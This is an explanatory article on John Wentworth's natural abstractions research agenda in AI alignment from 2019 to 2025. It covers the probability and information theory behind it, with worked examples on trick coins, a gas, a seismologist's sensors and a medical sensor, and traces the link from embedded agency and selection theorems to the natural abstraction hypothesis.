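# The natural abstractions research agenda, 2019 to 2025

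## The question behind the research and the probability it uses

The natural abstractions agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has led it since 2019 and publishes most of it on the internet forum LessWrong. The programme tries to explain why different minds end up with the same high-level concepts, using theorems about probability distributions. A natural abstraction is a high-level summary of part of the world that many different minds would come to use because of how the world works.

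The standard example is a gas in a closed box. Each collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. This uncertainty grows exponentially, so what the observer knew about individual molecules soon stops being useful for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful because collisions don't change them. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, concludes that after a short time the best possible forecast is the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution (the textbook statistical description of molecular motion) with those three numbers filled in. Temperature can replace energy, since each can be calculated from the other. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to rely on the same three numbers, however differently their minds work, as long as each started with some uncertainty about the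 molecules, as even the superintelligence would for a real gas.

In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth explained the loss of information in terms of digits. In one example, the state of a chaotic system is a single number written in binary. After one step, the first ten digits of the state depend on the first eleven digits of the starting state. After two steps they depend on the first twelve, and after ninety steps on the first hundred. An observer whose instruments read thirty digits starts to lose the ability to predict those ten digits after the twentieth step, and better instruments only delay this.

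*Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) reports an exchange in which Martín Soto asked Wentworth whether the right summary depends on what the observer wants. Soto suggested that pressure is useful to creatures who care about large-scale patterns, but not to someone who cares about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth answered that pressure would be natural for that person too. If they want to predict the particle's later position from earlier data on the same gas, the usual variables still summarise nearly all the relevant information in the earlier state. The forecast will be poor, but no other summary would improve it much.

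That seems right for the gas but less clearly right elsewhere. A commenter on Wentworth's early post *What is Abstraction?* (2019) gave a good counterexample, an agent that wants as many DNA strings as possible whose MD5 hash is a prime number (MD5 is a function that scrambles any text into a number of fixed length). This agent needs a concept that hardly anyone else would want. Wentworth granted the point but thought it minor because writing DNA as a string of four symbols is useful for a very wide range of goals, while hashes of those strings are useful for few. So on his own account, naturalness comes in degrees once goals are considered.

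Physicists had already found the variables for the gas. Nobody has a comparable derivation for trees, cars or water bottles, and the agenda's question is whether one exists: which summaries any capable observer would adopt, and whether anyone can prove it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace the main obstacle to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have completely different internal structures. They also cite some encouraging facts. People can talk to each other, neural networks seem to contain a great deal of structure that humans can interpret, and engineers can merge different networks and get something that works. (The networks are weaker evidence than human communication, since a network that learns from human text will pick up human concepts whether or not those concepts are natural.) In their view,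 a mathematical guarantee of convergence was still missing.

Wentworth thought this mattered for alignment because the things people value are themselves abstractions. On AXRP he said that he cares about things like his pants, windows and trees, not quantum field fluctuations. A theory that picked out the possible concepts in advance would leave far fewer candidates for what human values could be about. It would also help interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. If a network ends up with roughly the concepts people have, researchers with the right mathematics should be able to find them there, and in his yearly plans Wentworth hoped to find a good target for the AI's aims among them. He took the way children learn words as a sign that something must narrow the possible concepts. There are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort million-bit images into apples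 and non-apples, so brute-force learning would need around 2^1,000,000 labelled examples, but a baby needs only one or two. A commenter on the 2025 plan doubted that this approach would work for everything people value, because concepts such as love and humour may depend on the architecture of the human mind in a way that energy does not.

### Why probability, and how it works with two coin flips

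Probability here describes an observer's limited information, so it applies even if the molecules in the box follow deterministic laws. When Filan pressed Wentworth on this in the AXRP interview, Wentworth replied that an observer is a physical system inside the world, with far fewer atoms than the rest of it, and those atoms cannot encode the state of everything else. Many different microscopic states of the gas therefore produce the same observations, and the observer can't tell them apart.

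The later sections use about eight ideas from probability and information theory, and one small example is enough to illustrate them all. A bag holds two trick coins. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice without knowing which coin it is.

A **random variable** is a quantity that can take several values, with a probability for each. This example has three: the first flip X1, the second flip X2, and the coin's identity Λ. The flips are the observables, the variables a model has to predict. The coin's identity is a **latent**, a variable that nobody observes directly and that a model uses to explain the observables.

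A **joint distribution** assigns a probability to every combination of values. The heads-heavy coin gives two heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the other coin does so with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The two coins are equally likely, so the probability of two heads is the average, 0.41. Two tails also have probability 0.41, while heads then tails and tails then heads each have probability 0.09.

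**Entropy** measures uncertainty, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable whose value is certain has an entropy of 0. Each flip from the bag, taken alone, is as uncertain as a fair coin, so H(X1) and H(X2) are both 1 bit. If the flips were independent, the pair would have an entropy of 2 bits, but the four probabilities above give 1.68 bits.

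The missing 0.32 bits are the **mutual information** between the flips:

I(X1; X2) = H(X1) + H(X2) − H(X1, X2)

The mutual information between the two flips measures how much one reveals about the other. After a first head, the probability of a second head rises from 0.5 to 0.82, because the first head is evidence about the coin. The conditional entropy H(X2 | X1) is the average uncertainty that remains about the second flip once the first is known, here 0.68 bits.

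Now suppose the observer looks at the coin before flipping it. If it is the heads-heavy one, the second flip has a 90% chance of heads whatever happened on the first. The flips are then **conditionally independent** given the coin:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ)

Equivalently, the mutual information between the flips drops from 0.32 bits to zero once Λ is known, so all the information they shared was about the coin.

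The gas has the same pattern. Wentworth and Lorell consider chunks of gas that are small compared with the box but still contain a great many molecules. While the temperature is unknown, one chunk gives information about another, because both have the same temperature. Given the temperature, chunks that are not too close together are nearly independent. Any single chunk is also enough for a very precise estimate of the latent, whereas one coin flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin came out of the bag, and two flips still leave 0.26.

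More data closes the gap, as a worked example by Wentworth and Lorell illustrates. They take a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and flip it in two batches of 1,000. They compute that someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority result of the first. As a sanity check, they note that serious doubt remains only if the chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half. This covers around 6% of the possible coins, and the uncertainty for those coins is roughly 1 bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits.

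The two flips also give a small example of Quine's problem. A second observer, who has never heard of trick coins, might believe that the first flip is fair and that the second repeats it with probability 0.82. This observer assigns the same four probabilities, 0.41, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.09, so no bet on the two flips could distinguish the two observers. Yet the first observer explains the flips by a hidden coin, while the second can use X1, the first flip, as the latent. The flips are trivially independent given X1, because X1 is no longer uncertain once it is known. Observers who agree about the observables can therefore use different latents, so a proof of convergence needs some further condition.

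A **Bayes net** is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and it stands for a way of breaking up the joint distribution. For the coins, one arrow runs from Λ to X1 and another from Λ to X2. People often draw such a diagram in order to define a distribution. Wentworth and Lorell start from a distribution that they already have and treat the diagram as an equation about it, which holds or fails:

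P(Λ, X1, X2) = P(Λ) P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ)

An arrow allows a dependence but doesn't require one, so this diagram would also hold if all three variables were independent.

Real systems satisfy such equations only roughly, and the agenda measures how roughly with the **KL divergence** (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between two distributions P and Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. If someone stores outcomes that follow P using a code designed for Q, the divergence is the average number of extra bits they use per outcome, compared with a code designed for P. To test a diagram, P is the true distribution and Q is the result of breaking P up according to the diagram. Suppose a modeller forgets about the trick coins and draws the two flips with no arrows. Then Q gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 0.25, and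 the divergence is 0.32 bits, which is again the mutual information between the flips. When later results hold "within an error ε", ε is usually a bound on a divergence of this kind.

The same measure applies to the claim that one variable determines another. Wentworth and Lorell write "Y is a function of X" as a diagram with arrows from X to two copies of Y. The two copies can be independent given X only if X completely determines Y, and the diagram's error is the conditional entropy H(Y | X). The claim that one flip reveals the coin therefore has an error of 0.47 bits, the figure given above.

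Wentworth acknowledged early that these tools have limitations. Entropy and mutual information measure what an observer could work out with unlimited computing power, so encrypting a message does not reduce the information in it for anyone who also has enough information to decrypt it in principle. When a commenter on *What is Abstraction?* raised encryption, Wentworth replied that he was ignoring computational limits and expected a bounded version of probability theory to give a similar picture. He also said on AXRP that the probabilistic framework does not handle mathematical concepts such as groups and fields at all, although they are clearly natural. He expected the framework to generalise once someone found the right language, probably category theory (a very general theory of mathematical structure).

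### Milestones, 2019 to 2025

The answer to the opening question changed form several times. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) and *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) gave early versions, and *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) gave a later one. From 2023 the answer took the form of natural latents, including those in Wentworth's *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024). Most of the titles and dates below come from *Natural Abstraction*, the LessWrong forum's index of posts on the subject.

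| Date | Post or paper |
| --- | --- |
| By 11 December 2019 | What is Abstraction? |
| 2020 | Abstraction = Information at a Distance |
| 6 April 2021 | Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro |
| By 20 September 2021 | The Telephone Theorem |
| 2022 | Abstractions as Redundant Information |
| 20 December 2022 | The "Minimal Latents" Approach to Natural Abstractions |
| 16 March 2023 | Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques |
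| 15 May 2023 | The Lightcone Theorem |
| 27 December 2023 | Natural Latents: The Math |
| 7 June 2024 | Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures |
| 21 July 2024 | (Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents |
| 4 September 2025 | Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies |
| Around the end of 2025 | The Plan − 2025 Update |

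## The starting points: world models in physical systems and selection theorems

Wentworth came to abstraction from the older question of what an agent is. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems, had explained why the usual answers fail for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Wentworth's first long post on abstraction went through those problems one by one.

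### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters, Alexei, who is playing a video game, and Emmy, who is playing real life. Alexei's game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and he can hold all of it in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy is a small part of the world, is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, and has no clearly defined inputs and outputs. Standard theories of rational choice fit Alexei. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which starts with a probability for every computable environment and updates on what it observes. AIXI is uncomputable, so it is far bigger than any environment it has to learn about.

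Emmy can't reason like this because she has no room for even one complete hypothesis about the world. Besides precision, she loses many of the guarantees for Bayesian learning, which assume **realizability**, meaning that the true environment had a starting probability above zero. Even without realizability, a learner that gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 1/1024 will never fall behind that hypothesis's predictions by more than log₂ 1024 = 10 bits in total, however much data comes in. But the learner's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of latent variables may be bad. The second failure matters here because natural abstractions are supposed to be latents that different minds can agree on.

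Emmy can have a high-level model, with tables and chairs in it. Demski and Garrabrant think it fair to say that everything humans value exists only in such models. But standard probability theory does not explain well how a high-level model relates to a more detailed one, or when to switch between them.

They also point out that a small agent might know the true physics and the starting conditions exactly, and lack only the computing power to work out what follows. So part of Emmy's problem is computational, and entropy and mutual information don't measure that part.

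### When a physical system contains a model

A theory of agents like Emmy needs a way to tell whether a physical system contains a model of the world. In 2019 Wentworth tried to work this out for one very simple kind of model, in a post on what he called embedded Naive Bayes.

His example is a seismologist with several unreliable earthquake sensors and no training in statistics. She intuitively gives each sensor one score for going off and another for staying silent, then adds up the scores. Without knowing it, she is using a Naive Bayes model. The model has the same diagram as the trick coins, with a hidden cause θ (whether there is an earthquake) in place of the coin and the sensor readings in place of the flips.

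Her method works because readings that are independent given θ add up when written as log odds:

log₂ [P(θ | x) / P(not θ | x)] = log₂ [P(θ) / P(not θ)] + Σ log₂ [P(xᵢ | θ) / P(xᵢ | not θ)]

Suppose she has two sensors. The first scores +2 if it goes off and −2 if it stays silent, and the second scores +1 and −1. Read as log odds, +2 means that the reading is four times as likely during an earthquake, and −2 means that it is a quarter as likely. The only probabilities that fit both scores are that the first sensor goes off in 80% of earthquakes and 20% of the time when there isn't one. For the second sensor, the probabilities are two thirds and one third. If both go off, the total is 3, so the odds of an earthquake are 8 to 1, assuming even odds beforehand. Her scores may be badly wrong about the actual sensors, but that doesn't affect which model she is using.

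To get a test for any system, Wentworth started from whatever the system computes, f(x), and asked whether it can be read as a belief about some hidden θ. For each value of θ there must be functions G and gᵢ and a constant c such that, for every possible input,

G(f(x)) = c + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ)

G translates the system's output into log odds, each gᵢ is the evidence from one input, and c is the prior. This is a functional equation (the unknowns are functions), and whether it has a solution depends on f. For the seismologist, G can leave her total unchanged and each gᵢ can be her score for that sensor. Doubling G and every gᵢ also works, but then the first sensor going off counts as 16-to-1 evidence. So the equation can show that a system fits some Naive Bayes model, but not which one.

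If we replace her sum with an alarm that sounds only when both sensors go off, the alarm is silent for three of the four possible inputs, so the right-hand side must have the same value for all three. Switching on either sensor alone therefore doesn't change the right-hand side, so g₁ and g₂ are constant, and the right-hand side also stays the same when both sensors go off. The only solution is one where neither sensor is evidence of anything. The alarm could be useful and still fail the test, because its output merges cases that an exact Naive Bayes reasoner would keep apart.

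A commenter noticed that constant functions solve the equation for any f, so without further assumptions every system counts as containing a model. Wentworth agreed. The usual fix was to require the functions to be monotonic, but he thought people chose it mostly for convenience. He didn't yet know which assumptions were right, so the definition was incomplete. He liked it because nobody has to say in advance where the agent ends and the environment begins. One can take any chunk of a large computation and ask whether it contains a model. In the same discussion he said that the problems of embedded agents reduce to problems of abstraction, though his argument was still informal.

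### From embedded agency to abstraction

Wentworth had written up the argument by 27 August 2019 in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, which describes abstraction as throwing away information about a system while still being able to reliably predict some aspects of it. An engineer can treat a cluster of transistors as a single logic gate, where 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as zero. A street map of New York leaves out the potholes and water mains, but people can still use it to answer many questions about distance.

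He argues that abstraction should come first because a theory of embedded world models needs a theory of abstraction. An agent's map of the world is smaller than the world, so it has to leave things out unless some symmetry allows a perfect compression. The map is useful only if it still predicts something. He calls making such a map abstraction.

This turned a rather philosophical worry into two questions that look mathematical. The first is how to construct a map of a territory that discards as much information as possible but can still be used to answer a given class of questions. The second is which questions can be answered with a map much smaller than the territory, when only the territory is given. This second question comes close to asking for natural abstractions, because nobody has chosen the questions in advance. Wentworth uses trees as an example. Things with bark and branches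 usually also have leaves, so we can use a compact description of trees in general to make decent predictions about individual ones.

The hardest cases in *Embedded Agency* involve a map that changes the world it describes. If enough drivers follow a traffic app to the empty road, the road fills up. Wentworth wanted to solve ordinary maps first and expected the rules for self-referential ones to follow. Demski was less sure. He replied that leaving out self-reference allows many tempting simplifications, and that even probability might need rethinking once beliefs affect what they are about. He also wanted to study agents as they learn over time, because an agent with limited reasoning can't be expected to get any single decision right. Wentworth answered that people knew cats have goals, and roughly which ones, long before anyone understood how cats evolved. Demski thought this overstated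 the case, but he encouraged Wentworth to continue if he was making progress.

Another commenter on *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* pointed out that in research on games with hidden information, finding a near-optimal abstraction typically takes at least as much computation as solving the full game. If that holds more widely, finding the best summary of a system may take more computation than any real mind can do. Wentworth said the point sounded relevant and that he would look into it.

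### Bacteria, markets and trained networks

The other strand of Wentworth's early work began with real systems. He told Filan in the AXRP interview that he started with the bacterium E. coli and financial markets in parallel.

An E. coli cell finds sugar by comparing the current sugar concentration with the recent one. As Wentworth describes it, the cell attaches small chemical groups to a sensor molecule on its surface whenever the sensor detects sugar, and removes them at a steady rate. A further adjustment returns the number of attached groups to normal if the concentration stays the same, so a high number means the concentration is rising. The cell keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When it falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as gathering information and pursuing a goal, but their equations contain only concentrations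 and feedback loops. Wentworth wanted a way to derive the goal and the world model from the equations.

The markets puzzle came from **coherence theorems**, which roughly show that a trader whom nobody can drain of money through a series of offers must act as if it maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how much it values each outcome). Financial markets are also very hard to drain of money, so they ought to have a utility function. Wentworth looked for one and found an existing result that, in general, they don't. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap one for the other depends on how they got there, because some routes leave more of the wealth with people who like Apple.

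By October 2019 he had turned this into a general method, which he described in a post on characterising real-world agents. The method was to take the best available theory of agents, apply it to a real system, see where it fails, and repair it. The repaired theory still has to describe effective goal-seeking in general, so prospect theory, a psychological theory that predicts human choices well, wouldn't count. He accepted that we can't learn much from bacteria and markets about planned self-modification, which an advanced AI might be capable of, but thought it reasonable to begin with the simpler cases, as physicists developed Newton's theory of gravity before Einstein's.

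A commenter objected that a bacterium has no single set of wants. People ascribe wants to it because this is a convenient way to think, and several incompatible descriptions may work equally well. The commenter said the same of humans, since "the human plus their phone" is also a fairly predictable system. Wentworth's reply is an early statement of the idea behind the agenda. He thought some levels of description were natural independently of any observer, and gave the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow as an example. They track the average density and momentum in each small cell of fluid, and under suitable assumptions those quantities can be predicted from the same quantities in neighbouring cells. If a physicist also tracks the skew of the particle speeds, predicting it requires yet more statistics. If they drop the density in some cells, the predictions elsewhere fail. He expected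 "human", understood as an agent that wants things, to be a natural level in the same sense, with few similar descriptions that were equally natural. The argument is convincing for fluids, but extending it to humans was a conjecture, and he was still asking whether this was the right criterion at all.

The programme treated trained neural networks as a third product of selection, with gradient descent (the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors) in the role of evolution. Organisms are highly modular, and Filan's research had found something similar in networks. Wentworth wanted a theorem about when selection produces modules, but told Filan that researchers didn't yet have the right definition of a module. He said they were borrowing measures from graph theory, but the definition should depend on how information flows between parts. With a poor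 definition, he expected theorems to need strong assumptions and prove little.

### What a selection theorem is

Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, called this kind of result a **selection theorem**. Such a theorem concerns which agents a selection pressure will favour in some broad class of environments. The pressure may be natural selection, machine-learning training or economic profit. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introduction for newcomers, also includes a researcher's choice of which designs to keep and which to discard.

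A selection theorem's conclusion is about what Wentworth calls the agent's type signature, a term from programming. The type signature covers the agent's main components, what passes between them and the environment, and how they relate to the physical system that implements them. Most selection theorems establish only part of it.

Coherence theorems are his main example. The environment offers bets with outcomes specified in advance, and the pressure works against any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever happens. The resulting structure is a probability distribution, which the agent updates on its observations, and a utility function over the outcomes of the bets. The theorems leave out almost all physical detail. They assume that the agent interacts with the world only through the bets, and the agent has a utility function only in the sense that it behaves as if it had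 one, so a neuroscientist couldn't use the theorems to find the function in a brain.

The market failure led Wentworth to a second example, in which the agent has internal state. Suppose a committee has two members, each of whom can veto any trade. One values a share of Apple at 2 and a share of Google at 1, and the other has the reverse values. The committee will refuse to swap either share for the other. A single utility maximiser could refuse both trades only if it valued the two shares equally, and it would then give up Google for Apple plus a small payment. The committee would refuse that offer too if the payment were worth less than 1 to the member who prefers Google, so it has no utility function. Yet nobody can drain it of money, because any series of trades that returned it to the same shares with less cash would leave both members worse off, and one of them would have vetoed a step.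 In general, such an agent will be Pareto optimal over several utility functions, meaning that no available alternative is better by one of them without being worse by another.

Neither result includes a selection process. Wentworth thinks that is acceptable, because if one strategy strictly beats another, selection should favour it, other things being equal. But this supports conclusions about an agent's behaviour much better than conclusions about its internals because, as he pointed out on AXRP, a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and behave optimally with what looks like noise in the middle. He argued that if selected systems have recognisable concepts inside them, something more than optimal behaviour must explain them, such as strategies that still work when the data change a little.

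The LessWrong user DragonGod, reviewing *Selection Theorems* about a year later, called it the most promising approach of its type but doubted that "agent" was the right category. Base language models (trained to predict text and not yet tuned into assistants) are powerful but don't fit the usual idea of an agent, so theorems that apply only to agents might miss the systems that matter. Another reviewer had seen little research on selection theorems in the couple of years after the post and wondered if the problem was too hard for the field at that stage.

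### Which came first

The natural abstractions agenda predates the research programme called selection theorems, although one account says the agenda arose from selection theorems. *Selection Theorems* appeared on 28 September 2021, and a follow-up, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, on 1 October. By then Wentworth had been publishing on abstraction for two years, and the Telephone Theorem had been out for at least eight days.

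A looser version has more support. Wentworth says he was studying evolved bacteria and profit-seeking markets before he turned to abstraction. In the 2021 post he recommends the method he had described in 2019, with the same failed attempt on markets as an example. But the two strands overlapped from early on. In a comment of 8 October 2019, under the post on real-world agents, he said that abstraction had been his largest research focus for about a month. The sources support the view that both strands began with the question of what agents are, and that selection theorems got their name and programme later.

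The work on abstraction moved ahead partly because the work on selection needed it. Wentworth hoped to show that selection makes a system's internal organisation reflect the natural abstractions in its environment. He told Filan that this claim is substantive only if the internal organisation and the abstractions are distinct, which requires defining the abstractions without looking inside the system. The notion of an agent also depends on a boundary between agent and environment. Physics contains no such boundary, so Wentworth concluded that an agent is itself an abstraction.

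Filan wasn't persuaded that this made a general theory necessary, since "agent" is also a word and nobody needs the philosophy of language to study agents. Wentworth conceded that physicists had defined force and mass without any theory of abstraction, and that agency might turn out to be like that. He argued mainly that studying abstraction first would be faster, since nobody was quickly finding good definitions of agency directly, and he said that his work on abstraction was already improving his understanding of agents. That is only his own account, but he did keep agency as the goal. He introduced *Abstraction 2020*, the series of posts with his first formal definitions, as work towards a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency. One of its entries, *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models* (2020), asks how agent-like systems can be built from parts that are not agent-like.

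## 2019–2020: abstraction as information relevant far away

Wentworth's first definition, in *What is Abstraction?* (6 December 2019), formalises the idea of a map that answers a given class of questions, which he here calls queries. For a detailed model M and a set of queries Q, the abstract model consists of the probabilities P(Q | M). These probabilities contain exactly the information in M that affects the answers, a result he calls the minimal map theorem. The abstract model can therefore merge any detailed states that give the same probabilities for every query.

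In the trick coin example, suppose someone has flipped the coin from the bag twice and wants to predict a third flip. One head and one tail, in either order, leave the two coins equally likely, so the chance of heads is 50%. After two heads it is 89%, and after two tails 11%. The minimal summary is therefore the number of heads, without their order.

This works as long as somebody specifies the queries. For a gas, the queries are measurements such as pressure. But when Wentworth tells a friend he is going to play tennis, he can only describe the queries as everything whose probability changes when the friend hears the sentence. He admitted that this looked like cheating, because anything then counts as an abstract model of anything else. For example, a list of fire hydrants would be a perfect map of New York for questions about fire hydrants.

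John Wentworth already suspected that some abstractions were better than others. He called these natural abstractions, meaning large sets of queries that all need roughly the same information. He thought they were a property of the system itself, though a commenter disagreed on the grounds that ideas are in the mind. Wentworth still needed a way to choose the queries without first looking at the abstract model.

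### The medical sensor

Five days later Wentworth published a worked example, *Causal Abstraction Toy Model: Medical Sensor*. A device takes several readings M1, …, Mn of some fixed quantity X in a patient's body. Each reading has its own independent error. The device averages the readings, picks up a little more error as it starts and stops, and displays the result Y:

P(X, M1, …, Mn, Y) = P(X) · Π P(Mi | X) · P(Y | average of the Mi)

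The obvious abstraction is to replace the readings with their average M, which leaves a short chain, X → M → Y. Wentworth asked which queries about the full model this chain still answers correctly. A query can be about what one variable reveals about another, or about what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a certain value, which causality researchers write as, for example, do(M = 38).

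Suppose X is a temperature that is equally likely to be 37 or 38 degrees, and the device takes five readings, each a whole number from 32 to 42. A reading is correct with probability 0.9, and each of the ten wrong values has probability 0.01. Readings of 37, 37, 37, 37 and 42 average 38, as do five readings of 38. The device treats the two cases identically, so the average is all we need to predict the display. But the first set of readings favours 37 by 90⁴ (about 66 million) to 1, while the second favours 38 by 90⁵ (about 5.9 billion) to 1. Keeping only the average therefore discards nearly all the information the readings give about the patient's temperature.

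Wentworth fixed this by making M also keep the information relevant to X. As with the seismologist's sensors, the readings affect the probability of X only through the product Π P(Mi | X). For the normal distribution and many other textbook distributions, this product depends on the readings only through a sum Σ f(Mi), which statisticians call a sufficient statistic. In the temperature example, f is +1 for a reading of 37, −1 for a reading of 38 and 0 for anything else, so the sums are 4 and −5. The new M consists of the average and this sum. Sometimes the average is enough on its own, for example if the errors are normal with a known spread. If no simple sum exists, M has to include the whole distribution of X given the readings.

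The readings are independent of both X and Y given the new M, so Wentworth could put them back into the diagram with an arrow from M and recover some more queries.

| Query | M is the average | M is the average and the sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the display reveals about the temperature | Right | Right |
| What the five readings reveal about the display | Right | Right |
| What the five readings reveal about the temperature | Wrong | Right |
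| What the display reveals about the first reading | No such variable | Right, with the readings put back |
| Effect on the display of changing the temperature | Right | Right |
| Effect on the display of forcing M to a value | Right, though many sets of readings fit | Right, though several sets of readings may fit |
| Effect on the display of forcing one reading | No such variable | Wrong |

The last row fails because the arrow runs from M to the readings, so forcing one reading in the diagram changes nothing else. In the real device, changing a reading from 37 to 42 raises the average by a degree. Wentworth lists the top row's query among those the repaired model supports, but the short chain already answers it correctly, since the display depends on the readings only through their average.

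He called the repaired version natural because it still works inside a larger model. Suppose an infection affects the patient's temperature, and a nurse acts on the display. The readings are connected to the infection only through X and to the nurse's actions only through Y, so X and Y are the readings' **Markov blanket**, the variables that separate them from everything else. A summary that keeps all the information relevant to the Markov blanket also keeps all the information relevant to the infection and the nurse's actions, so neither needs a separate check. Inferring the infection from the average alone would give the wrong answer.

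So the diagram can supply the queries, which avoids the cheating problem. But a summary for the immediate neighbours can be enormous. The molecules on the surface of a chair collide with the air molecules next to them, so a summary with everything relevant to that air would have to include the position of every surface molecule, which people don't consider when they think about a chair.

### The definition

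In March 2020 Wentworth stopped asking the summary to satisfy the neighbours. His new definition, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, has four steps:

1. Model the world as a large network of variables, most of which interact directly only with a few others.
2. Choose a chunk of it, X.
3. Choose a set Z of nearby variables, which carry whatever influence X has on everything else.
4. Find a summary f(X) that contains all the information in X about the variables outside X and Z.

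In symbols, for any set Y of these far-away variables,

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

The idea is that noise in Z wipes out most of the detail in X before it reaches Y. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat another star as a point, because the exact distribution of mass inside it makes almost no difference at that range. The star's total mass, momentum and centre of mass still matter. Similarly, someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles can work out the Los Angeles streets without knowing the route through the Bay Area. They only need to know which highway they will take and roughly when they will arrive.

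Whether a detail matters can depend on other variables. If a program returns one of two numbers depending on a third, for instance, the third determines which of the two matters. Wentworth chose to average over everything else nearby. To judge whether one lump of mass in a star affects the sun's path, he averages over where the rest of the star's mass might be.

A reader of *Public Static*, Wentworth's tidied-up account from June 2020, wondered about the word "noisy". A brick wall hides what is behind it, but it seems odd to call the wall noisy rather than opaque. The reader also noticed that the equation holds either way, because it requires only that the detail doesn't reach Y. Noise is one reason the detail often doesn't reach Y.

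*Public Static* also extends the definition from one chunk to a whole system. Take chunks X1, …, Xk that are all far apart, meaning that none of them is among another's nearby variables, and give each its own summary fi. Then

P(X1, …, Xk | f1, …, fk) = Π P(Xi | fi)

The details of far-apart chunks are independent given the summaries. On a computer chip, for example, the exact voltages in distant groups of wires are roughly independent given the ones and zeros they represent.

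With two chunks the proof is short. It starts from P(X1, X2) = P(X1) P(X2 | X1). Since X2 is far from X1, it depends on X1 only through f1, and the last factor becomes P(X2 | f1). For the same reason, X1 provides information about X2 only through f2, so P(X2 | f1) = P(f2 | f1) P(X2 | f2). Writing P(X1) as P(f1) P(X1 | f1) and multiplying gives P(f1, f2) P(X1 | f1) P(X2 | f2), which is the result. Wentworth's proof adds further chunks one at a time.

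The summaries can still depend on each other. If X1 and X2 are two flips of a trick coin, each flip must be its own summary, because heads and tails lead to different predictions. The two summaries share all 0.32 bits of mutual information between the flips, and the coin's identity doesn't appear in either. An abstraction in 2020 was a function of one chunk, whereas the later natural latents are variables that several chunks share.

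Planning requires more than prediction, so Wentworth also gave a version for interventions. If two ways of setting X have the same summary, they must have the same effect on everything far away. The driver can decide to reach the highway by noon and leave the details for later only if those details make no difference in Los Angeles. Wentworth thought this was too strict for many physical systems. If someone pushes all the molecules in a small cell of fluid into one corner, a model that tracks only the average density of each cell will make wrong predictions. He suggested a weaker requirement, where the intervention picks a random detailed state from those that fit the summary. The difficulty is general. Xia and Bareinboim point out that most definitions of causal abstraction are not well defined when interventions with the same summary have different effects, and they propose a new type of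 abstraction for such cases.

Abstraction in programming is a special case where Z is empty. *Public Static* notes that the rest of a program depends on a function only through its inputs and outputs. The boundary is therefore sharp, and the abstraction doesn't require noise or distance.

### From a definition to a hypothesis about minds

The definition doesn't refer to minds, but Wentworth connected it to them in August 2020, in *Alignment By Default*. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about its trees, but finding a tree in it would require a complicated rule for picking out the right molecules. In many neural networks the corresponding rule is very simple, because a single neuron, or a single direction in the activity of a few neurons, responds to trees. Researchers had seen this with a variety of architectures and datasets.

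His explanation was that "tree" is a natural abstraction. He also added a condition to the definition: the summary shouldn't depend too much on exactly what counts as "far away". A network can't pass huge amounts of information between its parts, so it can't track the molecules in a tree. A summary of what matters at a distance lets it predict distant things with little computation. The molecular simulation doesn't need abstractions because it keeps all the detail.

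Wentworth named this idea the **natural abstraction hypothesis** in April 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The hypothesis combines a claim about the world with a claim about minds.

Wentworth claims that for most systems, the information relevant far away has many fewer dimensions than the system. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Billions of things could in principle affect the speed of a sled on a hill, yet an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent speed. Wentworth argues that science could hardly work if most systems were not like this.

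Wentworth hypothesizes that a wide variety of minds learn to use approximately the same summaries. If humans are among these minds, the summaries should match everyday concepts such as trees and cars. He treats this match as a separate claim to test, because AI systems could in principle all converge on concepts that people don't use.

The claim about the world could be true even if the claim about minds is false. Limited capacity gives a mind a reason to compress, but it doesn't follow that all minds compress in the same way. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* argued that the patterns a system learns depend on both the world and the system's built-in preferences. Brains and image networks both tend to favor patterns that recur, that occupy one region of space and time, and that consist of smaller patterns close together. The reviewer's example of a very unnatural concept was "head or thumb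 but not any other body part", which people can form but would almost never think of. The reviewer expected future systems to share these preferences because they are so useful, so the objection changes little in practice. It does mean that the definition alone can't show that different minds will learn the same abstractions.

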